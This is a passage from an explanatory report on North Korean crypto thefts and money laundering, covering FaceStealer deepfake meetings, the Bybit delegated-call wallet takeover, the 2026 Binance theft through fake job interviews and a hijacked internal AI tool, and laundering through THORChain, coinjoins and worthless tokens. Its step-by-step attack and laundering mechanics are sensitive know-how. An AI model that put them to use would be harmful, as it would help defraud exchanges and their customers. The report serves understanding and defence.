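Techzine reports that investigators attributed the attack to UNC1069, another of the FBI's seven names for the FaceStealer group. The FBI describes a very similar case without naming the package, which was almost certainly axios. An FBI official would say only that the news media had covered the case widely. *Stolen webcam clips of 900+ victims* (Zorz, 2026) reports that programmers download the package tens of millions of times a week, and that its maintainer recognised at least one person on the fake Teams call.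 The FBI has since seen the hackers approach other npm maintainers and, more recently, maintainers of packages for the programming language Rust.

### What AI has added

Officials have documented one use of AI in FaceStealer. The hackers have begun to make deepfakes (realistic artificial videos) from public photos and videos of well-known cryptocurrency figures and show them in the fake meetings. The FBI says the deepfakes need only be "good enough to pass as webcam video". They let the hackers impersonate people whose computers they have never broken into, and so approach people outside their earlier victims' circles.

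The FBI says that the scheme still relies overwhelmingly on genuine recordings, so deepfakes cannot explain most of the $400 million. The Hacker News gave a different impression by putting deepfake calls in its headline, as did the Department of Justice by calling the campaign "Super Intelligence-Enabled". The department was using new official vocabulary. Six weeks earlier, President Trump had ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, adds that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition, a deadline that fell after the FaceStealer announcement.

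The FBI says the hackers tailor their messages using stolen chat histories, which a person could read and copy from. Language models may also write some of the messages. They would be useful for imitating Ana's style or holding many conversations at once, and CryptoCore's members have used ChatGPT for other work. The FBI calls deepfakes one of the ways the hackers use AI, so there are probably others.

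The axios case is also unclear. Saayman wrote that the hackers had "cloned" the founder's likeness, which could mean they made a deepfake or just copied photos and profiles.

A deepfake that could hold a live conversation would change the scheme more. The hackers would no longer need silent footage or the excuse of a broken microphone, and asking the caller a question would no longer be a good way to spot a fake. The FBI describes the deepfakes only as video to play in a meeting, alone or alongside real recordings.

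### Why people are the weak point

The hackers don't need to break any cryptography with these methods, because they can persuade the owner of a private key to install a program that copies it. They also got around the protections on software packages. VentureBeat reports that npm had made stronger logins mandatory and shortened the life of many publishing credentials after earlier attacks, but the hackers used an older, long-lived credential stolen from the maintainer.

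The victims were not unusually careless. Patrick Grandy of the FBI's Los Angeles office said that FaceStealer could deceive "even the most experienced technical and security conscious computer user". Large companies are at a disadvantage because the hackers need to fool only one employee. If each of 200 employees has a 1% chance of falling for an approach, the chance that at least one does is 87%. Training that halved each person's risk would lower that chance only to 63%.

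The FBI's advice, which Zorz summarises, deals with most steps of a fake call. Datadog recommends a delay before installing new packages. The advice on coding tests in this table follows from the same reasoning:

| Step | Defence | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Message from a hijacked account | Confirm the meeting another way, such as by phone | Hackers may control several of the person's accounts |
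| Link to a fake meeting | Join through the official app with an invitation code | Hackers could host a real meeting |
| Secret recording | Keep the camera off until the other person can be seen, heard and spoken to | Protects the target's contacts more than the target |
| The "fix" | Never run a script or paste code to repair a meeting app | People forget this under pressure |
| Coding test | Run it on a separate computer with no wallets or work accounts | Applicants may not have one |
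| Altered package | Wait before installing a new version | Also delays genuine security fixes |
| Theft from an infected computer | Keep little money in browser wallets and store no recovery phrases on the device | Leaves the employer's systems exposed |

A phone call before the meeting is probably the most useful of these for an individual, since it can expose the fraud before any malware is involved. Someone who has already run the fake fix needs to create a new wallet on a clean device and move all their crypto there. Deleting the malware is not enough, because the hackers may have copied the old wallet's key and could use it later.

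Companies can also use defences that still work after an employee has made a mistake. Waiting a day before installing new versions would have kept the malicious axios off a company's computers, although this works only if somebody else examines the new version during that day. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Axios Supply Chain Attack via Compromised npm Account* recommended that companies that had already installed the malicious version go back to a safe one and remove the second package everywhere.

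A package's maintainers could also require two people to approve each release, so that hackers would have to fool or break into both. This works only if the second person can see what they are really approving, which the signers at WazirX could not.

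## The 2025 Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion in ether and related tokens from Bybit, a Dubai-based exchange that is the second largest in the world by some estimates. The coins were in a multisignature cold wallet, and every payment from it needed the approval of three people. The hackers altered the web page on which the signers reviewed payments, and the signers unknowingly approved the theft, so the hackers did not need their private keys. Five days later the FBI blamed TraderTraitor. The theft made up roughly 40% of all cryptocurrency stolen that year, by value, according to Fortune (2025).

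### Seventeen days inside the wallet supplier

Bybit managed the wallet through a website run by Safe, a company that supplies multisignature wallets. Two security companies investigated the theft, Sygnia for Bybit and Mandiant for Safe.

On 4 February a Safe developer downloaded what looked like a program for simulating stock investments. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) reports Mandiant's finding that the download gave the hackers control of the developer's laptop. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team thinks the hackers probably posed as recruiters and sent the program as a job test. The developer was one of very few people at Safe with high-level access to its systems.

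The hackers took session tokens from the developer's laptop. These temporary codes keep someone logged in after they have entered a password and passed a second check, so the hackers could use Safe's account at Amazon's cloud service without passing that check. They worked inside the account from 5 to 17 February and kept to the developer's usual hours to avoid attention, according to Cyber Security News' *Bybit Hack*.

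On 19 February the hackers changed the code of Safe's website. The new code did not change other customers' payments, so the site seemed to work normally for two days. When a Bybit signer approved a payment from the cold wallet, the code replaced the payment's instructions just before the signature. It then put the original instructions back, so that the next signer would also see an ordinary payment. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructs this sequence from the altered file.

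Bybit began a routine transfer on 21 February, and the code took effect at 14:13 UTC. Sikder (2025) reports in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* that the hackers removed the code from the website two minutes after the theft, but investigators confirmed what it did from files saved by the Chrome browser. Sygnia found no sign of a break-in at Bybit itself, according to DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*.

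The hackers seem to have chosen Bybit before or soon after they broke into Safe's systems. The monitoring team says one of them examined the wallet's address earlier that month. At least one other North Korean group had also looked for ways to alter Safe's web page. The same access might have let the hackers rob other Safe customers, but somebody would probably have noticed a wider attack sooner.

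### What the signers approved

Safe's web page showed the signers a transfer from the cold wallet to Bybit's hot wallet. Each signer then had to confirm it in their own wallet, which is separate from Safe's page. That wallet received the altered instructions, but it would have displayed them mostly as long strings of letters and digits. Some hardware wallets don't show the details of a payment before the user approves it. Rivas and colleagues did not know which kind the signers had.

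The most important difference between the two payments was the type of operation. Bybit's usual transfers were simple payments of ether, while the altered one was a delegated call, in which a wallet runs an outside program as if it were part of its own code. A signer who checked the operation type could have stopped the theft. But Rivas and colleagues found that Bybit had made a legitimate delegated call on 14 January to move some tokens, so even a signer who noticed the difference might have thought it was normal.

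Bybit's wallet consisted of two programs on Ethereum. The first held the coins and stored the address of the second, which contained the rules, including the requirement for three signatures. For every payment, the first program looked up that address and followed the rules it found there. A delegated call was dangerous because the program it ran could change anything the wallet stored, including that address.

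The hackers had put a program on Ethereum and named its only function "transfer" to make it look like an ordinary token payment. When Bybit's wallet ran it, the program replaced the address of Safe's rules with the address of the hackers' own rules. The hackers could then withdraw everything without any more signatures.

The thieves took 401,347 ether. According to *RiskTagger* (2025), they also took about 113,000 tokens that represent staked ether (ether that its owners have locked up to help run the network). Some accounts therefore put the loss at about 400,000 ether and others at about 500,000.

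The table shows which safeguard failed at each step:

| Step | Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into the laptop | Few Safe staff had high-level access | The hackers fooled one of them |
| Entering Safe's cloud account | A second login check | The developer's session had already passed it |
| Altering the web page | Safe controlled its own code | Nothing compared the published code with an approved version |
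| Collecting signatures | Safe's server handled them | It apparently accepted signatures that did not match the payment; Safe has since added a check |
| Approving the payment | Three people had to sign | All three relied on the same page |
| Carrying it out | The wallet enforced its own rules | The rules allowed signers to replace them |
| Releasing the coins | Bybit had no final check of its own | Anyone holding the signatures could submit the payment |

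The last two failures would have been the easiest to prevent. Bybit needed the wallet mainly for plain transfers, and Rivas and colleagues point out that a wallet built only for those would have had no delegated calls for the hackers to exploit. They also suggest an internal service that compares each signed payment with a list of permitted ones. *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026) also faults Bybit for having too little independent checking of what its staff were about to sign. Bybit had also had a warning seven months earlier in the WazirX theft, which apparently worked in much the same way.

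Banks in Europe must already guard against this kind of substitution by making each customer approval code valid only for a specific amount and payee. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) proposes a stricter version for exchanges, in which several independent machines each work out what the exact instructions would do before signing them. This would have exposed the Bybit payment unless the hackers had also broken into those machines.

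### How Bybit stayed open

Customers rushed to take their money out. Bybit completed 350,000 withdrawals in the 12 hours after the theft, according to AAP's *New Glassnode Report*, a press release about a study of the exchange's recovery. Withdrawals soon passed $4 billion, nearly three times what the hackers had taken.

Bybit had to deal with both a loss and a shortage of ether. Suppose an exchange owes its customers $10 billion and holds $12 billion in various coins. If it loses $1.5 billion, it is still solvent, with $10.5 billion left. But if all the missing coins are ether, it may be unable to pay customers who want their ether back immediately. If it stops paying them, other customers have good reason to withdraw their coins too.

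Bybit replaced the stolen ether with loans from other firms, deposits from large holders and purchases on the market. The loans and deposits ended the shortage, but Bybit would have to return that ether, so the $1.5 billion had to come out of its own money. The monitoring team confirms that Bybit covered its customers' losses.

WazirX lost less than a sixth as much as Bybit but had to stop normal operations, because its loss was a much larger share of what it held. By May 2025, traders could buy and sell larger amounts on Bybit without moving the price than before the theft.

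### From frozen tokens to bitcoin in ten days

The hackers first exchanged hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of staked-ether tokens for ordinary ether on decentralised exchanges, because issuers can freeze some such tokens. North Korean hackers usually start this way, according to Elliptic, a tracing company cited by The Daily Hodl.

Within two hours of the theft, the thieves had split the money across 50 wallets holding about 10,000 ether each, according to CryptoNewz's *Bybit Hack Proceeds May Now Be Routed Through Mixers*. They then sent smaller amounts from these wallets through chains of new addresses. Addresses are free to create, but an investigator has to follow each one and work out whether it still belongs to the thieves.

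The hackers then converted most of the ether to bitcoin. *FlowShield* (2026), a study of software for tracing laundered coins, found that each day they varied how they split the funds, swapped them for other coins and moved them between blockchains. They often traded between ether and DAI, a stablecoin with no central issuer. Because this pair is heavily traded, they could sell large amounts without getting a much worse price.

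*The Bybit Hack* and *Bybit Hack Update*, both by the tracing company TRM Labs, give the pace for the first ten days. CertiK's *Skynet DPRK Crypto Threats Report* gives the figure for the first month.

| Time since the theft | Progress | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | At least $160 million laundered, and probably over $200 million | 11% to 13% |
| 5 days | Over $400 million laundered | 27% |
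| 10 days | All the ether moved to new addresses | Most of it converted to bitcoin |
| 1 month | Ether converted to bitcoin | 86.29% |

The hackers moved more than $1 billion between the fifth and tenth days, or over $200 million a day. *LOCARD* (2026) found that swaps from ether to bitcoin surged between 1 and 3 March on THORChain, the service the hackers used most.

### How THORChain works

THORChain lets people exchange coins on one blockchain for coins on another without opening an account. Its operators, who run computers called nodes, jointly control vaults of coins on each blockchain. To exchange 100 ether for bitcoin, a user sends the ether to a THORChain vault on Ethereum, with a note giving a Bitcoin address. The nodes detect the deposit, agree on how much bitcoin it is worth and together sign a payment from a vault on Bitcoin, because no single node has the vault's whole key.

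Unlike Ronin's bridge, THORChain pays out real bitcoin that other people have deposited. It keeps bitcoin and ether in separate pools, each paired with THORChain's own token, RUNE. Swapping ether for bitcoin means selling ether for RUNE in one pool and using that RUNE to buy bitcoin in the other. Node operators must lock up RUNE as a bond, which they can lose if coins go missing from their vault.

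The pools could handle far more stolen ether than they held at any one time. Each sale made ether a little cheaper on THORChain than elsewhere, so other traders had a reason to buy it there with bitcoin. Their bitcoin refilled the pool for the next sale. These traders did not need to know where the ether came from.

THORChain processed $5.9 billion in swaps between 22 February and 3 March and earned $5.5 million in fees, according to The Defiant's *Should THORChain Have Processed Bybit Hack Funds?*. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said in early March that 72% of the stolen money had gone through THORChain. That is about $1.1 billion, less than a fifth of the volume. Some of the rest was probably traders restoring prices that the hackers' swaps had moved, and some may be the same money counted in both pools it passed through. Even if the hackers paid all the fees, THORChain cost them only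 about 0.5% of the money they moved through it, not counting any losses from worse prices.

### Could the nodes have stopped it?

In late February, three of the operators voted to halt ether trading. Three votes were enough to stop a blockchain's trades, but four could overrule them, and other operators did so within minutes. Oleg Petrov, a developer who had written code to block the hackers' funds, called this "decentralization in action". CryptoSlate's *Thorchain faces developer exodus amid North Korean money laundering scandal* lists Petrov among the validators who voted, but ForkLog reports that he ran no node and could not take part.

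THORChain has intervened for other reasons. In January 2025, a month before the theft, its operators froze withdrawals from its savings and lending programmes because it could not cover about $200 million in debts. Rekt's *THORChain* describes how the network automatically stopped trading and signing when thieves took $10.7 million from one of its own vaults in May 2026. The operators could therefore have halted trading in February 2025, even if they disagreed about when to do so.

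Blocking only the hackers would have been harder, because they could keep sending ether from new addresses. But Lim reports in *Bybit Hackers Launder Funds Through Thorchain, Shattering Daily Volume Record* that Chainflip, a smaller rival, did change its software to keep them out. A complete halt on ether trades would have worked on THORChain too, but it would also have stopped honest users.

People who opposed a halt argued that a neutral network should not judge its users. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Erik Voorhees pointed out that the operators of Ethereum and Bitcoin had also processed the hackers' transactions, and that investigators could see everything on the public ledgers. The comparison is weak because a Bitcoin miner adds a payment to a ledger, while THORChain's nodes controlled the bitcoin the hackers wanted and signed the order to pay it. A handful of Bitcoin miners also couldn't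 vote to suspend their network, as THORChain's nodes could.

The operator known as TCB, who had voted for the halt, warned that companies would not send money through a service that let such flows pass, and that THORChain had too few operators, too tightly controlled, to resist pressure from regulators. Another developer, known as Pluto, resigned over the decision. Taylor Monahan, an investigator at the wallet company MetaMask, angrily noted that THORChain had frozen its own users' savings but none of the stolen money.

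The operators also had a financial reason to carry on. The price of RUNE rose from $1.21 on the day of the theft to $1.63 six days later, but soon fell back to $1.21. One user wrote that the money was all coming from North Korean hackers, "but who really cares". ParaSwap, a trading service, faced the same issue on a smaller scale, having earned about $100,000 from the hackers' swaps. When Bybit asked for the fees back, ParaSwap's members disagreed about whether returning them would betray the principle of neutrality.

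A halt would probably have slowed the hackers considerably. By April, according to Zhou, more than 84% of the stolen ether had been converted through THORChain, which suggests that the hackers had no other route of similar size and cost. They could have used smaller bridges, but the conversion would have been slower and probably at worse prices. Other hackers were still using THORChain in April 2026 to launder money from the KelpDAO theft, according to Bloomberg's *Hackers Behind $300 Million Crypto Theft Now Laundering Loot* (2026).

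### Mixing and waiting

In earlier thefts, North Korean hackers often used mixers as soon as they had converted the coins, but mixers were too small to take all the money stolen from Bybit at once. TRM Labs estimated that the mixers Wasabi and CryptoMixer usually handled between a few million dollars and perhaps $10 million a day. At $10 million a day, one mixer would have needed about five months to process the whole sum.

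TRM Labs saw only a first batch of bitcoin reach mixers in early March, after the hackers had finished moving the money from Ethereum. By 21 April they had sent 944 bitcoin through Wasabi, worth about $90 million, or 6% of the total. They also used CryptoMixer, Tornado Cash and Railgun, but Zhou still considered more than two-thirds of the stolen money traceable. This evidence contradicts the law firm Paul Hastings, which wrote that the hackers had put the vast majority of the money through mixers within days.

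The hackers first left much of the bitcoin where it was, which gave them time to send it through mixers slowly and to find brokers who would buy large amounts. The monitoring team describes such storage as a normal stage of North Korean laundering. According to the team, the hackers usually go on to mix the bitcoin again, move it to another blockchain and exchange it for a dollar stablecoin, which they sell to brokers.

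### Why a visible trail did not stop the money

Elliptic labelled the hackers' first addresses within 18 minutes of Bybit confirming the theft, according to Hacken's *Inside the Hunt for the Bybit Billion*. TRM Labs said that almost anyone patient enough could follow the coins until they reached the mixers. THORChain did little to hide the trail, because its records connect each deposit with the payment it produced. *Bridging the Opacity* (2026) matched ether that the hackers sent on Ethereum with the bitcoin they received, without using the bridges' own lookup services.

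But tracing could stop the coins only if they reached someone able and willing to block them. The hackers got rid of the tokens that issuers might freeze, traded on exchanges that ran as software, and then used a service whose operators had voted not to intervene.

The speed and number of transactions also made the money harder to trace. By April the hackers had converted about $960 million of it into 10,003 bitcoin in 35,772 wallets, according to ForkLog. That is an average of about $27,000 per wallet. An exchange that received a deposit from one of these wallets would have had to connect it to the theft through a long chain of addresses before the customer withdrew the money. Nick Carlsen, a former FBI expert at TRM Labs, calls this tactic "flood the zone", because the hackers overwhelm investigators and compliance staff with rapid transactions on many platforms at once.

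An investigator who follows coins into a mixer may pick the wrong withdrawal and spend days tracing an innocent user's coins. TRM Labs says its own tools can often trace coins through mixers, but it expected people with only public tools to make many such mistakes.

Zhou's figures for 21 April show that tracing alone did little to stop the money. About 69% of it, roughly $1 billion, was still traceable but had not been blocked, 28% had "gone dark" and less than 4% was frozen, even though Bybit offered rewards for help in stopping it.

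The monitoring team reported that by September 2025 the hackers had converted all of the money into cash, which can't be literally true if some of it was still frozen. In August 2026 Bybit (2026) announced that it was suing North Korea in a US court and had won an order freezing stolen assets it had located. It had not identified the people holding the assets, so the lawsuit names them as John Does.

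## The 2026 thefts, from Drift and KelpDAO to Binance

On 29 October 2026, hackers took $6.34 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest exchange. That was more than four times the Bybit theft and probably the largest theft in history. Two days later the FBI blamed the North Korean hackers it calls TraderTraitor, an accusation North Korea denies. The hackers broke into three engineers' computers and then had Binance's own systems sign the payments.

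Three other large thefts linked to North Korea came before the Binance theft in 2026. In April, thieves took about $285 million from Drift, an exchange that runs as software on the Solana blockchain, and about $292 million from KelpDAO, which issues tokens for staked ether. At Drift, they got holders of administrative keys to sign transactions in advance without understanding them, as WazirX's key holders had, and later used these transactions to take over the exchange. KelpDAO's bridge had even fewer independent checks than Ronin's. It relied on a single verifier to confirm transfers, and the thieves fed that verifier false data. In October, the exchange Bitget said North Korean hackers had stolen more than $387 million from it (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*).

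### Three engineers' computers

Binance published its first report on the theft on 3 November. The report is the victim's own account, and the hackers had destroyed some of the evidence. Richard Teng, Binance's chief executive, said the hackers' tools had deleted themselves and their traces along the way.

According to the report, the attack began in June, when an engineer on Binance's wallet team searched online for a popular AI coding tool and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that installs other software. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) cites a person familiar with the case as saying that the hackers had advertised their copy, so it appeared above the real one in search results. Binance noticed the infection, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. By then the hackers had learned the engineer's role and who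 else worked on the wallets.

In September the hackers approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack* gives the fullest summary of this part of the report. Someone posing as a project director wrote to the engineer through a real recruitment site and mentioned the engineer's experience at Binance. A supposed personnel manager held the first interview and shared personal social media posts to build trust. The second interviewer claimed to be the chief executive of a company that did not exist, and asked the engineer to download a coding test onto a work computer. Setting up the test ran hidden code, which replaced part of a legitimate programming tool and connected the computer to the hackers' server. Binance's security software did not detect it.

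These interviewers had to hold a conversation, so silent recordings like those in the FaceStealer calls would not have been enough. People could have played both parts without deepfakes.

Binance says it stopped 57 other suspected North Korean attempts in 2026, including fake interviews, infected browser extensions and fake video-meeting apps. If the September interview was the only attempt that got past its defences, Binance stopped about 98% of the attempts.

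On 20 October the hackers used the second engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more computers. One belonged to the engineer whose machine Binance had replaced in June, and the other to a third engineer, who also worked on the wallets. The first engineer's computer held a credential for starting new programs on Binance's servers.

Nine days later, the hackers logged in to the third engineer's computer and used the first engineer's credential to start their own program. The program sent payment requests to Binance's signing service, the system that authorises payments from its wallets.

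Binance had protected its private keys against theft with multi-party computation, a method in which several machines each hold a share of a key and produce a signature together without ever assembling the whole key. A thief who copies one share cannot spend anything. But these machines signed requests that came from Binance's own systems, and the hackers were now sending requests from inside those systems. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published within hours of the theft, reported no evidence that any private key had leaked.

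The hackers took the money at Binance from hot wallets, where payments are largely automatic, whereas at Bybit they had to deceive three people into approving a payment from a cold wallet. The stolen coins were less than 4% of the about $171 billion that customers held at Binance, so the exchange seems to have kept most of its coins offline.

### Four minutes and four hours

The table shows the main events of the theft, with times in UTC. The values are rough because they use prices from about a day later, when most coins had fallen by around 5%.

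| Time | Event | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| 20:05 | Hackers log in to the third engineer's computer and run their script | — |
| 20:05 to 20:09 | 233.46 million XRP leaves five hot wallets | $290 million |
| Next | 970,500 SOL, 44.2 million OP and 18,270 bitcoin leave other wallets | Over $1.5 billion |
| 20:20 | 50 signed authorisations give the hackers' program partial control of a main Ethereum wallet | — |
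| 20:24 | The program takes 167,464 ether and 1.6 billion USDT, a dollar stablecoin | $2 billion |
| 23:56 | The last transfer takes 2,962 ether | $6.6 million |
| 00:10 | Binance removes the program's authority over the wallet | — |

The XRP that left in the first four minutes was worth about as much as everything the thieves took from KelpDAO. The transfer at 20:24 was larger than the whole Bybit theft.

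A recent change to Ethereum let the hackers take so much in one transfer. Normally, the owner of an Ethereum address must sign each payment with its key. The change, a standard called EIP-7702, lets the owner instead sign an authorisation for a program to act for the address, for example to make several payments at once. The hackers had the signing service produce 50 of these authorisations. AsiaOne describes them as 50 signing transactions, but Onchain Diary found all 50 inside one transaction on the blockchain. The hackers' program could then empty the wallet without another signature. Tomlin (2026), in *How the Binance hack happened on-chain on Ethereum*, found that they used this method on at least one Ethereum address and ordinary transfers on others.

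Bybit's signers had also given the hackers' program control of a wallet when they thought they were making a payment. Binance at least had a way to take control back, but doing so took almost four hours.

An internal alert about large transfers had prompted Binance to investigate and suspend withdrawals. The suspension stopped payments through Binance's own systems, but the hackers' program ran on Ethereum and no longer needed those systems. To cancel the program's authority, Binance had to sign a new instruction with the wallet's key. That key was split across machines so that no single person or machine held it. This made the key harder to steal but slowed the emergency response, because Binance had no procedure for making the machines sign a cancellation and its staff had to devise one during the theft.

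Binance probably lost much less to the delay than it did in the first few minutes. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *North Korea Is Allegedly Using Elon Musk and Cartoon-Themed Meme Coins*, reports that the hackers needed just 20 minutes to take the money. The last transfer, more than three hours later, was about 0.1% of the total. Even well-rehearsed staff would have had to complete the cancellation almost immediately to save most of the money.

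Limits inside the signing service would have helped more. If the service had signed only ordinary payments, the hackers would have had to request each transfer separately, and Binance could have stopped them by shutting the service down. A cap on how much the wallets could send in an hour would have reduced the loss further, although it might have delayed customers on a busy day.

### How much the AI tool mattered

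Onchain Diary points out that Binance has not explained how the hackers used its AI tool. Many companies let such tools read their code and documents, and some let them run commands on employees' computers. If Binance's tool could act on several engineers' machines, the hackers may have been able to reach all of them by controlling one employee's account. Or they may have used it only to search for passwords or to learn how Binance's systems fitted together, which would have saved them some searching but given them no new access.

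The other steps in the theft did not need AI. North Korean hackers had used fake interviews, infected coding tests and stolen credentials for years. They had also moved from one employee's computer to more valuable ones at Bangladesh Bank and Sky Mavis without an AI tool.

The tool did not make this theft unusually quick either. The Binance hackers took several weeks to get from the September interview to the theft, while the Bybit theft came 17 days after a developer at Safe downloaded the infected program. Without the tool, the Binance hackers might have needed more time or had to fool another engineer, but there is little reason to think they would have given up.

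The tool helped the hackers reach two engineers' computers, but they then needed a stolen credential and an ordinary script to reach the exchange's wallets. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, overstates the tool's role by writing that the hackers used it "to take control of the exchange's wallets".

It is harder to tell whether the hackers used AI of their own, because much of that use would leave no evidence at the victim's end. They could have used a language model to write to the engineer or draft the script. This would be unsurprising, since North Korean hackers have used ChatGPT to build false identities and debug code. A model would have saved them work, but skilled programmers who speak good English could have done the same things without one.

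AI did help the hackers in a more ordinary way in June, when an engineer's search for an AI coding tool led to the infected download. Any popular program could have served as bait, but new AI tools work especially well because so many programmers are installing them for the first time.

Binance said it would invest more in detecting attacks with AI, set up a fund for security research and work with leading AI companies. If the hackers used the internal tool they hijacked to act on other employees' computers, restricting what such tools can do there would address this attack more directly.

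### How Binance covered the losses

Binance stopped deposits and withdrawals on the night of the theft and reopened on 1 November. Bybit had stayed open after its own theft, but its investigators found no break-in at Bybit itself. Binance's own signing service had been making payments to the thieves, so the company had good reason to check it before using it for more payments.

The company immediately promised to cover every customer's loss. Binance (2026) said it had set aside more than $6.34 billion and was drawing on its emergency fund (the Secure Asset Fund for Users), part of the insurance fund for its futures market, and its own treasury. Regulations required it to keep the rest of the futures fund.

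Binance then had to exchange this money for the particular coins its customers had lost. By 31 October it had replaced about 90% of the stolen assets, including all the bitcoin, ether and other major tokens. The rest were less heavily traded tokens, which Binance bought from private dealers as well as on the open market. By 4 November it had replaced 98% of the stolen assets.

These percentages measure what Binance bought, not what it recovered from the thieves. Even if it got back all $2.85 billion that issuers and other companies froze, it would still have lost about $3.5 billion.

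Binance also published a proof of reserves, a calculation that lets customers check that an exchange holds at least as much of a coin as it owes them. The full proof took 40 to 50 hours to compute. It is good evidence that Binance had replaced the major coins, but weaker evidence about the company's finances, because it does not cover Binance's other debts.

Customers seem to have been reassured. EconoTimes' *Binance Records $4.72 Billion in Net Withdrawals After Reopening* (2026) reports that withdrawals exceeded deposits by $4.72 billion in roughly the first two days after the reopening. These net withdrawals were larger than the first rush of withdrawals at Bybit but only about 3% of the assets on Binance.

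### Laundering by program

The thieves began moving the coins immediately. The FBI saw them convert the coins mainly into ether, which no issuer can freeze. By 2 November, according to Greig, the tracing company Elliptic had counted about 12,000 wallets on 11 blockchains and about 40,000 transactions. The money moved to a new wallet every 25 seconds on average. At that rate, filling 12,000 wallets takes about three and a half days, nearly all the time since the theft, so the transfers can hardly have paused.

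Chainalysis, another tracing company, thinks the launderers planned this in advance. Its investigator Pierce Vaughn said the next stage started as soon as a wallet received money or a market had enough coins to trade against.

The speed makes simple checks much less useful. An exchange might check a customer's address against a list of stolen funds in the morning and find nothing, but stolen coins could arrive there that afternoon. Elliptic therefore warned that companies could not rely on a single check of an address or on a fixed list.

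Tom Robinson, a co-founder of Elliptic, described the laundering as "on autopilot" but thought it was probably automation under human supervision, not the work of an AI agent. A conventional program follows rules written beforehand, such as splitting any deposit and sending the parts to new wallets. An AI agent would be given a goal, such as avoiding freezes, and choose its own steps as conditions changed.

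Elliptic based its view at least partly on the timing, which looked programmed. This evidence is reasonable but not conclusive, since an agent could run a program that moves coins at regular intervals. A stronger reason to agree with Elliptic is that the job did not require an agent. Most of the 40,000 transactions were probably variations on a few simple steps, and people could intervene when a service blocked one. A program that does the same thing every time is also easier to trust with billions of dollars. The launderers may still have used AI to write the program, which transaction records would not show.

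It is also unclear whose program it was. Michael Barnhart says TraderTraitor quickly hands stolen coins to Chinese launderers, who may already have been moving the money by then.

One new laundering technique attracted a lot of attention but moved little money. The launderers created worthless tokens, including one with a picture of Elon Musk, and traded them against real coins in pools on decentralised exchanges. Because the creator of such a token can set almost any price for it, one of the launderers' addresses can pay a high price for the tokens and another can collect the money from the pool. On the blockchain this looks like a bad investment instead of a transfer between two addresses with the same owner. Elliptic found at least six of these tokens, but Harrison Dupré reports that only about $430,000 had passed through them, less than 0.01% of what the hackers stole. The launderers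 may have been testing the method or found that large trades in an unknown token were too conspicuous.

### The money by late November

Much more of the money went through services that North Korean hackers had used before. AsiaOne's *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* (2026) reports estimates by Chainalysis and Elliptic that over $600 million had gone through THORChain by 27 November, though Elliptic cautioned that this could count some money more than once. After the Bybit theft, about $1.1 billion went through THORChain in around ten days. The Binance launderers had far more to move but used it much more slowly, as they didn't need to hurry once they held ether.

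The FBI had published the thieves' addresses on 31 October and asked companies and other services, including the operators of THORChain, to block them. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs called it "pretty extraordinary" for the FBI to single out a service this way. THORChain's website says the service does not censor transactions. Its co-founder Chad Barraford said 98% of its trading served people's financial freedom, and that criminals would find another service if it closed.

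Without THORChain, the thieves would probably find another way to launder the money, but it might not be as cheap. TRM Labs estimated that THORChain had earned up to $1 million in fees from the laundering, less than 0.2% of the money that passed through it.

A further $342 million had gone through coinjoins, most of them organised by someone using the name Kruw. In a simple coinjoin, 100 people might each put 0.1 bitcoin into one transaction and each receive 0.1 bitcoin at a new address. Anyone can see the 100 payments in and the 100 out, but not which belong together. As with Tornado Cash, a coinjoin gives less protection when many of the coins belong to the same launderers.

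The Bybit thieves sent about $90 million through the coinjoin service Wasabi in their first two months. The Binance launderers moved nearly four times as much through coinjoins in half that time, or about $12 million a day. Elliptic estimated in early November that the Binance thieves controlled about $3.28 billion. Even at $12 million a day, they would need around eight more months to put the rest through coinjoins.

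Some of the money probably went through both services, because THORChain can supply the bitcoin that a coinjoin needs. Even with no overlap, more than two-thirds of what the thieves controlled had not yet passed through either service.

Redbord expects the laundering to take months or even years. North Korea does not need to cash out much of the stolen money to profit from the theft. The $342 million that had gone through coinjoins is nearly as much as the monitoring team's low estimate of what all the remote IT workers earned in 2024. To spend that money, however, the launderers still have to find a buyer for the bitcoin, most likely an over-the-counter broker.

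## The brokers who turn stolen coins into cash and goods

North Korea can't pay for most imports in bitcoin, so it has to sell most of its stolen coins for ordinary money. It usually sells them to over-the-counter brokers, who buy cryptocurrency outside an exchange for cash or bank transfers. According to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, these brokers are usually in China, though North Korea has also used a broker in Russia and a payment company in Cambodia.

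### How a broker pays

Suppose a North Korean agent wants to exchange 1 million USDT for yuan. The agent sends the tokens to a broker in Shenzhen, who keeps a cut and pays the agent from yuan already in Chinese bank accounts, perhaps collected from people who bought cryptocurrency the week before. The bank sees one Chinese customer paying another. No money crosses a border, so no correspondent bank can refuse the payment, and the blockchain shows only tokens moving between two addresses.

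The yuan often goes to accounts with bank cards from UnionPay, China's main card network. Chinese citizens hold some of these accounts for North Korea, and North Koreans run others under Chinese identities. In 2017, according to the monitoring team, a Chinese trader laundered stolen bitcoin and paid the proceeds into an account at the Agricultural Bank of China in Dandong. The account was in the name of Wang Yanhong but belonged to Jon Chang Hyok, one of the three hackers US prosecutors later charged over the bank and cryptocurrency thefts.

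Brokers also need accounts at ordinary exchanges to resell the coins. Local helpers lend their names for some of these, so that an exchange checking identities finds a real person with no obvious connection to North Korea.

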